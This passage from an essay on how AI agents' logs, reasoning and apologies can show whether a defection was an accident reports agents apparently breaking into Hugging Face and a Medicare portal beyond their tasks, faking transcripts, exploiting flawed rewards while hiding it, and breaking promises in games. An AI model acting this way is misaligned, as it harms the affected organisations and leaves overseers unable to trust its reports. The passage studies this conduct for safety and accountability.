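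At least one agent stayed out of the activity. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes an agent that decided to avoid it because it was malicious. That agent probably ran the same model as most of the agents that joined, so attestation of the model would not have distinguished it from them.

The most convincing authentication in this case came from a match between OpenAI's and Hugging Face's findings, without hash chains or special chips. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. To fake that match, someone would have had to plant the same details in both companies' records.

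### When players can read each other's code

Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) describes the limiting case of transparency, in which each player submits a program to play on their behalf and each program can read the other's text before it moves. Suppose Ann and Ben both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, always mean to cooperate. Otherwise, always mean to defect."

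With 5% noise, each player can expect 19 points over a game. If Ann submits a different program, Ben's program will select defection in every round, and she can expect at most 1 point. Cooperation is an equilibrium even if they play only one round.

Ben also no longer needs to keep Ann cooperating by retaliating after about 41% of her defections. He checks her program before the first round and she can't change it afterwards, so he can safely excuse every slip, and she doesn't need to apologise for any.

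Exact matching is fragile, since one extra space in Ann's program would make Ben's program defect. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. It can cooperate with programs whose text differs from its own.

Language models are far from either version. Nobody can work out from a model's billions of numbers whether it will cooperate. Two agents could compare fingerprints to confirm that they run the same model, but their instructions and everything they read later also affect their behaviour, so Ben would have to check those too.

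### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Based on the agents' written reasoning, METR disagreed with the obvious explanation for why they broke into a site that hosts test data, which is that they wanted to steal the answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives that explanation in its summary of OpenAI's first report.

An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs in the test were impossible to hack in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and within hours they worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that a scorer would disqualify any agent that got an answer the wrong way. According to METR, they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked.

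OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers. Nobody could have guessed their motive from their actions alone. This case is the best support for the third premise, because the agents' written reasoning pointed to a motive that is stranger than the plausible one but fits the evidence better.

It also shows that a company can truthfully call something an accident even when its agents acted knowingly. OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended, but METR found that the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. Hugging Face can treat the attack as an accident on OpenAI's part when deciding whether to forgive the company. But to judge whether it will happen again, Hugging Face needs to know why the agents were willing to attack, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had produced that behaviour.

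### Written reasons and real causes

A self-report is faithful if it matches what produced the action, and an agent's written reasoning may not be faithful. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note claiming that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

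An AI agent's explanation of its answer can leave out what influenced it. "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (Anthropic, 2025) tested models on questions that came with a hint about the answer. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks with a flaw that earned it points for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six versions it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

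Suppose the reasoning of deliberate defectors reveals their intent 25% of the time, and an honest agent's reasoning is never mistaken for a deliberate defector's. Ben would identify about 24 of the 95 deliberate defections in the original game. The chance that a remaining defection was an accident would rise only from 0.32 to 0.39.

Unlike following a hint, though, carrying out a long plan usually requires a model to write notes. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR argue in *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* (2025) that written reasoning is much more revealing when a model needs it to do the task. The Hugging Face agents worked for days and had to coordinate with hundreds of others, so their reasoning is probably better evidence than you would expect from the 25% figure.

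How often a model's reasoning misleads also depends on the test. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses ordinary questions without planted hints and looks for pairs such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" where a model answers yes to both and gives a plausible argument for each. This happened with 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, the same model that usually did not mention the hints in Chen and colleagues' test.

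*Lie to Me* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how easily an observer can detect what matters from a model's reasoning. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out a key factor, and this varies sharply between model families. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines differences between open-weight models' reasoning and their answers. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

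*Lie to Me* also describes a more direct test, in which researchers cut the written reasoning short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer probably didn't depend on that reasoning. METR couldn't run this test on the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

Using an agent's reasoning as evidence could also make it less honest. The Hugging Face agents wrote openly about faking their transcripts, apparently because they assumed no scorer would read their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on such text. If partners started punishing agents for what they wrote there, developers would gain by training models whose reasoning looks innocent.

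### Training a model to confess

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train honest self-reports directly in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025).

1. A version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request as usual.
2. It then writes a confession, which lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed them and mentions any doubts.
3. Another model grades the confession for honesty alone. The grade has no effect on the reward for the original answer.

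OpenAI tested the model on 12 sets of tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. The headline result was that the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases, but that is a percentage of all responses, including those with nothing to confess. When the model misbehaved, it confessed about 74% of the time on average. The researchers attribute most of the missing confessions to the model failing to recognise that it had done anything wrong.

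If 74% of deliberate defectors confessed and no honest agent confessed by mistake, the chance that an unconfessed defection was an accident would rise to 0.65. That would be a large improvement on the 0.39 from written reasoning, although the two rates come from different models and kinds of misbehaviour.

The training works on the same principle as Dvorak and Fehrler's rule for honest reports. The model loses nothing on its main task by confessing, so it has no reason to lie. But if Ben ends the relationship after each confession, a confession could lose Ann 18 points, which gives her a reason to retrain her agent or stop asking it to confess. Ben would have to use attestation to verify that she was still running the honest model with the original request for a confession. He would also want to see that the request was sent after every defection, since she could omit it after the ones that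 looked worst.

### The Medicare portal

The second case shows how long a record can go unused. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents the government released to parliament to trace what followed.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
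|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 22 September | OpenAI briefs officials | 95 |
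| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI had a record of the breach for up to 54 days before discovering it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) explains that OpenAI found the breach while reviewing other incidents after the Hugging Face attack. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI says it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts".

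OpenAI wanted to send a well-checked account, which delayed any account by about four weeks. Sending a short warning in August would have taken almost no effort. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it is "better to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed that the breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email. OpenAI's records therefore revealed something that the victim would probably have missed.

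The email didn't settle what had happened. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and Services Australia searched its own logs to check that the agent had done only what the email described, according to Information Age. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had been doing until the briefing on 22 September. Two days later, the prime minister still said he assumed the research had a commercial purpose, while OpenAI described it as an internal test. The government also hadn't yet established whether OpenAI had broken the law or why Australia's own security agencies had noticed nothing.

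### What the checking cost

Reading a log can take very little work. If Ann and Ben disagree about one parcel, Ben needs only a few entries, and software can find them in seconds. Such a check probably uses up far fewer than the 20 or so points at which accurate audits start to waste more than destroyed payments do.

For the Hugging Face investigation, METR planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and published its report 44 days after the attack ended. It used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript, not counting anyone's time. OpenAI's wider search for similar incidents costs far more. Information Age reports that the company is spending over $500,000 a day to review around 50 petabytes of data, and has notified more than 100 organisations.

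These sums are small compared with the damage such agents could do, but nobody would spend $300 to find out why a parcel was late. The fourth premise therefore holds for short logs and for disputes with a lot at stake. It is least plausible when the mistake did little damage and the log is very long.

METR says that it couldn't have covered so much material in the time without AI agents, which often managed further agents, but using them also made the investigation less reliable. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One analysis agent described another agent's disguised attempt to change Hugging Face's code but didn't make clear that the attempt was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since other agents had approved the change. METR found no clear case of lying but isn't confident that it would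 have noticed one.

Such errors matter as much as the price, because a sufficiently unreliable audit is worse than a costly apology even when it is free.

METR still doesn't know why a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment on 12 July. It also couldn't work out why some of them thought Hugging Face might be hosting the programs they had to attack.

### Who controls the log

The party under suspicion usually owns the records. OpenAI chose the dates METR could investigate, agreed with METR on seven questions, and selected the transcripts. METR warned in a draft that the first 285 or so transcripts contained only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack. OpenAI checked, estimated the share at roughly 30%, and then supplied a nearly complete set.

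OpenAI also had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. To protect trade secrets, it allowed the report to include only 30 of the more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning that METR had submitted, and cut details of how it trained the main model. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it. It also admits that it had a reason to be tactful, because companies that dislike such reports may not invite investigators again, and that this affected some of its editing.

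*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, including the false entries in its transcripts. So it seems too strong to argue, as one commenter does, that an investigation on these terms shouldn't count as independent at all. But a partner who knows that the other side can withhold or redact records should be as suspicious of gaps in them as of a missing log.

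Ann has an honest reason to withhold parts of her agent's log, because it contains other customers' names and addresses, which Ben has no right to see. A hash chain lets her hide some entries while Ben checks the others. In the toy version, Ann can show Ben the text of the second entry and give him only the numbers 41 and 23 for the other two. He can still calculate 38 and confirm the entry about the van breaking down at 09:20. But one of the two hidden entries shows that his parcel never left the depot.

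## Apologies by AI agents, to each other and to people

A perfect log doesn't guarantee the fifth premise from the previous section, that partners respond correctly to what the records show. Ben can read that Ann's agent left his parcel at the depot, believe that it did so by mistake, and still refuse to deal with her again. He can also forgive her for something the agent did on purpose. Researchers have tested how AI agents and people respond to an agent's words, payments and displayed emotions, all of which are weaker evidence than a log.

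### Four models that could apologise

Ufeoshi and colleagues ran their prisoner's dilemma between August and October 2026 on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. Each model played only against a copy of itself. The experiment used three payoff tables, and scores were penalties, so lower was better.

| | Conventional | Mild | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 each | 2 each | 5 each |
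| Both defect | 6 each | 8 each | 8 each |
| Only one defects | 0 for the defector, 10 for the other | The same | The same |

Each trial had four steps.

1. The researchers told both copies how the last round had gone, for example that one had defected while the other cooperated.
2. Each copy decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and picked a reason for its decision from a list that included remorse, repairing trust and politeness.
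3. Each copy saw what the other had decided and written.
4. Both chose whether to cooperate or defect, and the trial ended.

In 480 of the 8,640 trials, the copies knew only about the last round. In another 7,680, they also knew about the round before it, including who had apologised. In the final 480, a copy that apologised could also take on some of its partner's penalty.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely when they hadn't. Claude's apologies depended heavily on who had apologised in the previous round. After exploiting its partner, Claude apologised about 70% of the time if both copies had apologised in the previous round, but only 23% of the time if it alone had.

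Mistral apologised as often after being exploited as after exploiting its partner, and when it had information about only the last round, it apologised every time in both situations. In two of the payment trials that Ufeoshi and colleagues reproduce, the victim and the offender both wrote, "I regret my choice and aim to rebuild trust for future cooperation." This is a clear case of pooling, since nobody could tell from that sentence which copy had done the harm.

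### What happened after the apology

The next table covers trials in which one copy exploited the other and then apologised. The first two columns of figures come from the trials without payments, and the rest come from the trials that allowed them.

| Model | Offender cooperated after a free apology | Victim cooperated after a free apology | Offender paid | Average payment | Both cooperated after a payment |
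|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after making a free apology. But they apologised after almost every defection, so a partner who knew which model it faced would have learned little more from the apology. Claude's apologies were more informative. After exploiting its partner, it cooperated 73% of the time if it had apologised and 41% if it hadn't.

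An apology from Mistral could even predict less cooperation. After a round in which both copies had defected, Mistral cooperated 49% of the time if it apologised and 94% of the time if it didn't. The same apology can therefore call for opposite responses, depending on which model wrote it.

The offenders' stated reasons predicted later cooperation no better. When offenders knew about the earlier round and said they wanted to repair trust, both copies then cooperated in about 74% of Claude's trials but only 23% of Mistral's. Both defected in about half of Mistral's trials.

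Some of this may be confusion rather than bad faith. The prompts that Ufeoshi and colleagues quote label defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", and some models mixed them up. Claude once proposed that both copies "cooperate with OptionA", and both then defected. In another trial, it took on two of its partner's penalty points while recommending Option A, and both defected again. A partner that followed such advice would defect while believing it was cooperating.

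Other agents broke their word. In one trial, Claude proposed that both agents choose Option B, then defected against a partner that chose it. Ufeoshi and colleagues picked these exchanges as illustrations, so the exchanges don't show how common either problem is. They also cite recent work that found gaps between what agents commit to and what they do, including *When agents lie* (2026) by Shi and colleagues.

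### Whether the victims were too harsh

GPT-5.5's victims defected in 34% of trials, although the offender that had just apologised nearly always cooperated. Retaliating some of the time can still be the right response, because the offender's original defection was deliberate and, as in Ann and Ben's game, such defection would be profitable if victims never retaliated.

Suppose these games had a 0.9 chance of continuing after each round. Under the conventional and mild tables, defecting against a cooperator saves 2 points. If the victim retaliates once in the next round while the offender cooperates, the offender's penalty rises from 2 to 10, an expected loss of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 points. Defection therefore stops being profitable if the victim retaliates after about 28% of defections (2/7.2). Under the harsh table, defecting saves 5 points and one retaliation has an expected loss of only 4.5,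 so defection would remain profitable even if the victim retaliated once after every defection.

By that standard, GPT-5.5's victims retaliated about as often as they should have under two of the tables. Claude's, at 24%, were slightly too lenient, while Gemini's (54%) and Mistral's (79%) were harsher than necessary. The comparison is rough because the percentages pool all three tables, and it doesn't show that any model reasoned this way.

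Each trial ended with the next move, and on that move defecting gave the lower penalty whatever the partner did. A victim minimizing only its penalty on that move should always have defected. But the prompts described the game as repeated, so a model could reasonably have played as if more rounds would follow.

### What the payments added

GPT-5.5 paid an average of 4.4 points, which was more than an offender saved by defecting under the conventional and mild tables but less than it saved under the harsh one. Its victims accepted every payment and cooperated, as they should have if they expected the game to continue.

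The payments may not be the reason victims who received paid apologies cooperated more often than those who received free ones. About 94% of the free apologies in that comparison came from trials in which the copies also knew about an earlier round, which might have given the victim another reason for distrust. The payment trials left out that earlier round. GPT-5.5 paid in 29 of 30 cases, so the payment trials contain only one free apology for comparison.

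Gemini's trials provide better evidence that paying helped. After exploiting its partner, Gemini apologised without paying in 22 trials. It cooperated in all of them, but its partner defected in 18. In the eight trials where Gemini paid, its partner always cooperated.

Ufeoshi and colleagues warn that they can't infer cause and effect, because the models chose whether to pay. This is less of a problem than it would be with people. Victims facing the same payoff table received the same instructions and had no memory of earlier trials, so Gemini can't have paid friendlier partners more often. It could have paid more often under one table, but it paid at a fairly stable rate across them. So the payment, or the words that came with it, probably changed the victim's choice.

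Claude showed the opposite pattern, with both copies cooperating after three of its 14 payments and nine of its 16 apologies without payment, though chance could explain the difference (p ≈ 0.07). The Mistral offender paid every time and cooperated in 18 of 30 trials, but its victim cooperated only once. An offender that pays and intends to cooperate gains nothing from its payment if its partner almost never cooperates.

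These payments changed the penalties shown in the next prompt but affected no later score, so a model could give away five points as easily as two. That makes them closer to cheap talk than to the costly apologies in Ann and Ben's game.

The experiment also contained no accidental defections. The researchers told the offender that it had chosen Option A, and nobody mentioned a chance of error. An apology could express regret or promise better behaviour, but it couldn't truthfully say the choice was an accident. The results therefore show how models respond to a partner that admits or glosses over a deliberate defection, the case where forgiveness is hardest to justify.

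Each model interacted only with copies of itself, so the results also provide little evidence about mixed pairs. Apologies from a Mistral agent might badly mislead a Claude agent that had learned to trust apologies from other Claude agents.

### Messages before every round

Messages can also make agents change their choices less often. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, on the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. Two copies of the same model played each other for ten rounds without being told how many there would be. In half the games, each agent sent one free sentence before every move.

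In the prisoner's dilemma, messages raised the share of cooperative moves from 59% to 82%, and the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated from 42% to 72%. Across all four games, the agents changed their move from one round to the next 64% of the time without messages and 19% of the time with them.

The agents' alternation had a different cause from the alternation between two tit-for-tat players. Without messages, 80% of Qwen agents and 86% of Granite agents in the prisoner's dilemma switched moves after every round. They behaved much the same way in a game where cooperating is always the better move. Both agents often switched together, which two tit-for-tat players who open with the same move never do. Lorè and colleagues mention that the models may have avoided repeating the last letter they had written.

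Much of the gain therefore came from reducing the models' switching. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages raised cooperation by 47 percentage points for Qwen and 27 for Granite, but by only about 10 for Falcon and Gemma, which had switched far less to begin with.

Lorè and colleagues tested whether the content of messages mattered by replaying the agents' decisions with different text just before the choice. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced the expected rate of switching by 12.9 points, and four irrelevant sentences, beginning with "The sky is blue", reduced it by 7.4 points. When the same sentences appeared as a message from the partner, the rate rose by 8.2 points. Qwen's choices therefore depended both on what the text said and on who seemed to have written it. For Falcon, the irrelevant text had about the same effect as the real message.

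In another replay, which came closer to an apology, Lorè and colleagues varied the partner's last move and then added a message in which the partner promised either to seek mutual benefit or to put its own score first. After the partner had chosen the move that means defection in the prisoner's dilemma, the promise of mutual benefit made Gemma's choices 24 points less stable than the selfish message did. After the other move, it made them 12 points more stable. Gemma's response evidently depended on whether the message matched the partner's recent behaviour.

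That is sensible, but the test pooled all four games and measured only how stable the choices were. Less stable choices could mean that the model was ready to forgive or that it no longer knew what to expect. No moves went wrong by accident, so there were no slips to explain in the messages.

### Telling a model that its partner makes mistakes

The possibility of accidents changed how GPT-4 played. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 played ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the rest. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine.

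GPT-4 scored 90 points this way. It would have scored 72 if it had returned to cooperation in round 2, because mutual cooperation gave each player 8 points a round and exploiting a cooperator gave 10. But the pair's combined score was 100 instead of 154. GPT-4 had no selfish reason to forgive, because the number of rounds was known and the program never retaliated.

When Akata and colleagues then told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, including the first. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again after that player defected.

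The first statement suggests a partner that is certain to cooperate and can therefore be exploited safely, whereas the second suggests one that sometimes makes mistakes but may still respond to how others treat it. The second also makes the defection look unintentional. Either difference could explain why GPT-4 forgave, as could a learned association between the word "mistake" and forgiveness.

The information came from the experimenters, a reliable source, rather than from a partner with a motive to make excuses. The result shows only that one early model, GPT-4 from 2023, could use a trustworthy statement about noise.

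An agent can also show that its defection was a slip by cooperating again, if its partner notices. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) matched language models against 240 classical strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models detected a change in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds, although they adapted less well than humans. If an agent's partner takes that long to notice, a credible message could still spare both of them several rounds of retaliation.

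### An algorithm that keeps its word

People can cooperate with a machine about as well as with each other if it sends messages they understand and then follows through on what it said. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a learning algorithm called S#, several years before the current language models.

S# contains a set of ready-made strategies and picks one that is expected to give a good enough payoff, favouring those that fit its partner's proposals. Each strategy comes with its own messages, so the same strategy chooses the moves and generates the messages announcing the plan.

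In the last of three studies, 66 volunteers played the prisoner's dilemma and two other games against S# or another person, without knowing which. Being able to send messages from a fixed list doubled the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated, whether the partner was S# or human. S# sent significantly more threats and expressions of hatred than people did, and less praise.

Pairs of S# agents cooperated the most. Crandall and colleagues attributed this to the fact that S#, unlike people, rarely breaks promises or abandons cooperation that is going well. They estimated that human pairs would have done nearly as well if people had kept their word and stayed loyal.

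A message from S# is a better guide to the sender's next move than one from Mistral, because when S# proposes cooperation, its strategy is already set to cooperate. In the experiment by Ufeoshi and colleagues, each model wrote its apology in response to one prompt and chose its move in response to another, and nothing forced the move to match the apology.

In Crandall and colleagues' games, players always saw each other's choices and no moves were made by accident, so S# never had to explain an accidental move. With a small addition, it could probably do so truthfully, because its current strategy specifies which move it should have made. It is unclear whether people would believe the explanation, particularly if they knew it came from a machine.

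### Regret on an animated face

Displayed regret works only if the behaviour that follows supports it. In an experiment from *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation* (de Melo and Terada, 2020), 321 people played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They thought they were playing with other participants, but the partner was a script with an animated face.

The script followed either a generous strategy, which rewarded cooperation and mildly punished defection, or an extortionate one, which cooperated just often enough to make cooperating worthwhile for the other player. With each strategy, half of the participants saw a cooperative face, which showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after the script exploited the participant. The others saw a competitive face, which showed regret after mutual cooperation and joy after the script exploited the participant.

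De Melo and Terada found that, overall, the cooperative face raised people's cooperation by about 10 percentage points and the generous strategy raised it by about 31. The face made a clear difference with the generous strategy (p = 0.003) but no detectable difference with the extortionate one (p = 0.447). The direct test of whether the face's effect differed between the two strategies gave weaker evidence (p = 0.068).

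The pattern makes sense because regret predicted cooperation more reliably from the generous script than from the extortionate one. After exploiting a participant who had cooperated, the generous script always cooperated in the next round, while the extortionate one did so only 54% of the time. Participants also rated the generous partner's emotions as more genuine, at 4.9 out of 7 compared with 4.0. They seem to have judged the same animated face by what the partner did.

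Displayed emotion can also work against an agent that cooperates. *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations* (de Melo, Terada and Santos, 2021) found that people use a player's emotions both to forgive defectors and to punish cooperators. A player who cooperates but looks disappointed about it may therefore gain less trust than one who defects and looks sorry. *Evolution of indirect reciprocity under emotion expression* (Correia da Fonseca, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of signal as error-correcting.

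A facial expression can help correct errors only if it depends on what the player intended. In de Melo and Terada's experiment, the regretful face appeared after every exploitation, whatever the reason, so it couldn't have helped anyone tell an accident from a deliberate act.

### What people want from a machine that failed

People who know they are dealing with a machine may care less about its intentions than about whether it will work next time. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies published between 2020 and 2023 on apologising robots, chatbots and other systems. It also describes mixed results from earlier research. In one 2017 study, an apology made people like a robot again but did much less to restore their view of its intelligence.

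When a coffee-serving robot spills a drink, people want to know whether it will spill the next one, and they can't learn that from an expression of regret. They seldom suspect the robot of spilling the drink out of spite.

Harland and colleagues list twelve components of a good apology. Eleven concern what the offender says and how they treat the victim while saying it. These include taking responsibility, explaining what happened, promising reform and asking for forgiveness. A language model can quickly produce all eleven. The twelfth is demonstration, which means carrying out the promised repair and reform. Harland and colleagues' earlier Act-Assess-Apologise framework includes demonstration. According to Ufeoshi and colleagues, an agent built this way identifies behaviour the user dislikes, apologises and then adapts its later actions to the user's preferences.

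How people respond to a machine's apology also depends on whom the machine blames. Kim and Song (2021), cited by Ufeoshi and colleagues, showed that the success of an agent's apology depended on how the agent presented it and assigned responsibility for the failure. *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026), a review of psychological theories about human-computer interaction, treats a clear account of who was responsible as necessary for any effective repair.

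Such an account is harder for an AI agent to give than for a person. If Ann's agent leaves a parcel at the depot, the cause could be the model, Ann's instructions or a wrong address from Ben. Ben learns nothing from a humble "I was careless" if the real cause was an instruction that Ann still hasn't corrected.

The same review claims that trust is harder to repair with machines than between people, and that a single major failure can destroy it permanently. That seems too sweeping. In Crandall and colleagues' games, people cooperated as much with a machine that could talk as with other people. But those players didn't know they were facing a machine, and the review also describes recent experiments in which people changed how they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a language model depending on whether it appeared to be human. An apology that works when people don't know it comes from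 a machine may therefore fail once the agent says it is a machine.

Turel and Cui (2026) compare how apologies from AI systems and from humans affect people's reliance on the source after an error. Reliance is a more demanding measure than how sincere an apology sounds, because someone who relies on a system again has something to lose if it fails. But Harland and colleagues note that too much trust in a machine puts its user at risk, so an apology that restores reliance without fixing the fault leaves the user worse off.

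### Can a free apology separate accident from design?

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised after almost every deliberate defection. If Ann's agent did the same and also apologised after every accident, its apologies would not help Ben tell the two apart (a pooling outcome), and his estimate would stay at 0.32.

Human apologies are more informative than language models' because many human offenders don't apologise. Strang and colleagues' experiment gives an upper estimate of 35% for the share of deliberate defectors who apologise. At that rate, an apology would raise the probability that a defection was accidental from 0.32 to 0.58. Models seem to lack this reluctance. Ufeoshi and colleagues cite research on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in which language models often apologised to satisfy a user without really changing their behaviour. Such an apology indicates that somebody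 complained, whether or not the model was at fault.

Longer words and other small signs of effort are also unreliable in a model's apology, because the model produces them with almost no effort. Harland and colleagues build on the theory that people unconsciously apply the same social habits to computers as to each other. If that theory is right, people may assume that a machine's apology took effort when it didn't.

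A model can apologise without claiming an accident. In the GPT-5.5 message that Ufeoshi and colleagues reproduce, "Sorry for choosing OptionA again", the model openly admits a choice. If a model admitted its deliberate defections and claimed an accident only when one had happened, its messages would perfectly distinguish the two. They would do so because the model was honest, even though sending them didn't reduce its payoff.

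But Ann controls how honest her agent is. A person who dislikes lying can't easily stop disliking it when there is money to be made, but Ann could add a line to her agent's instructions to make it blame every late parcel on the van. So Ben could believe a free claim of accident only if he could also check the agent's model and instructions, or its log.

An experiment could test how far models would go along with an owner who profits from undetected defections. The researchers would reverse one move in twenty and tell only the agent that made it, then let the agent send a free message. Some agents would have such an owner, and others would have neutral instructions. The share of deliberate defections that each group passed off as accidents would give L directly. The researchers could also randomly replace some messages before they reached the partner, to measure how much the partner's forgiveness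 depended on the words.
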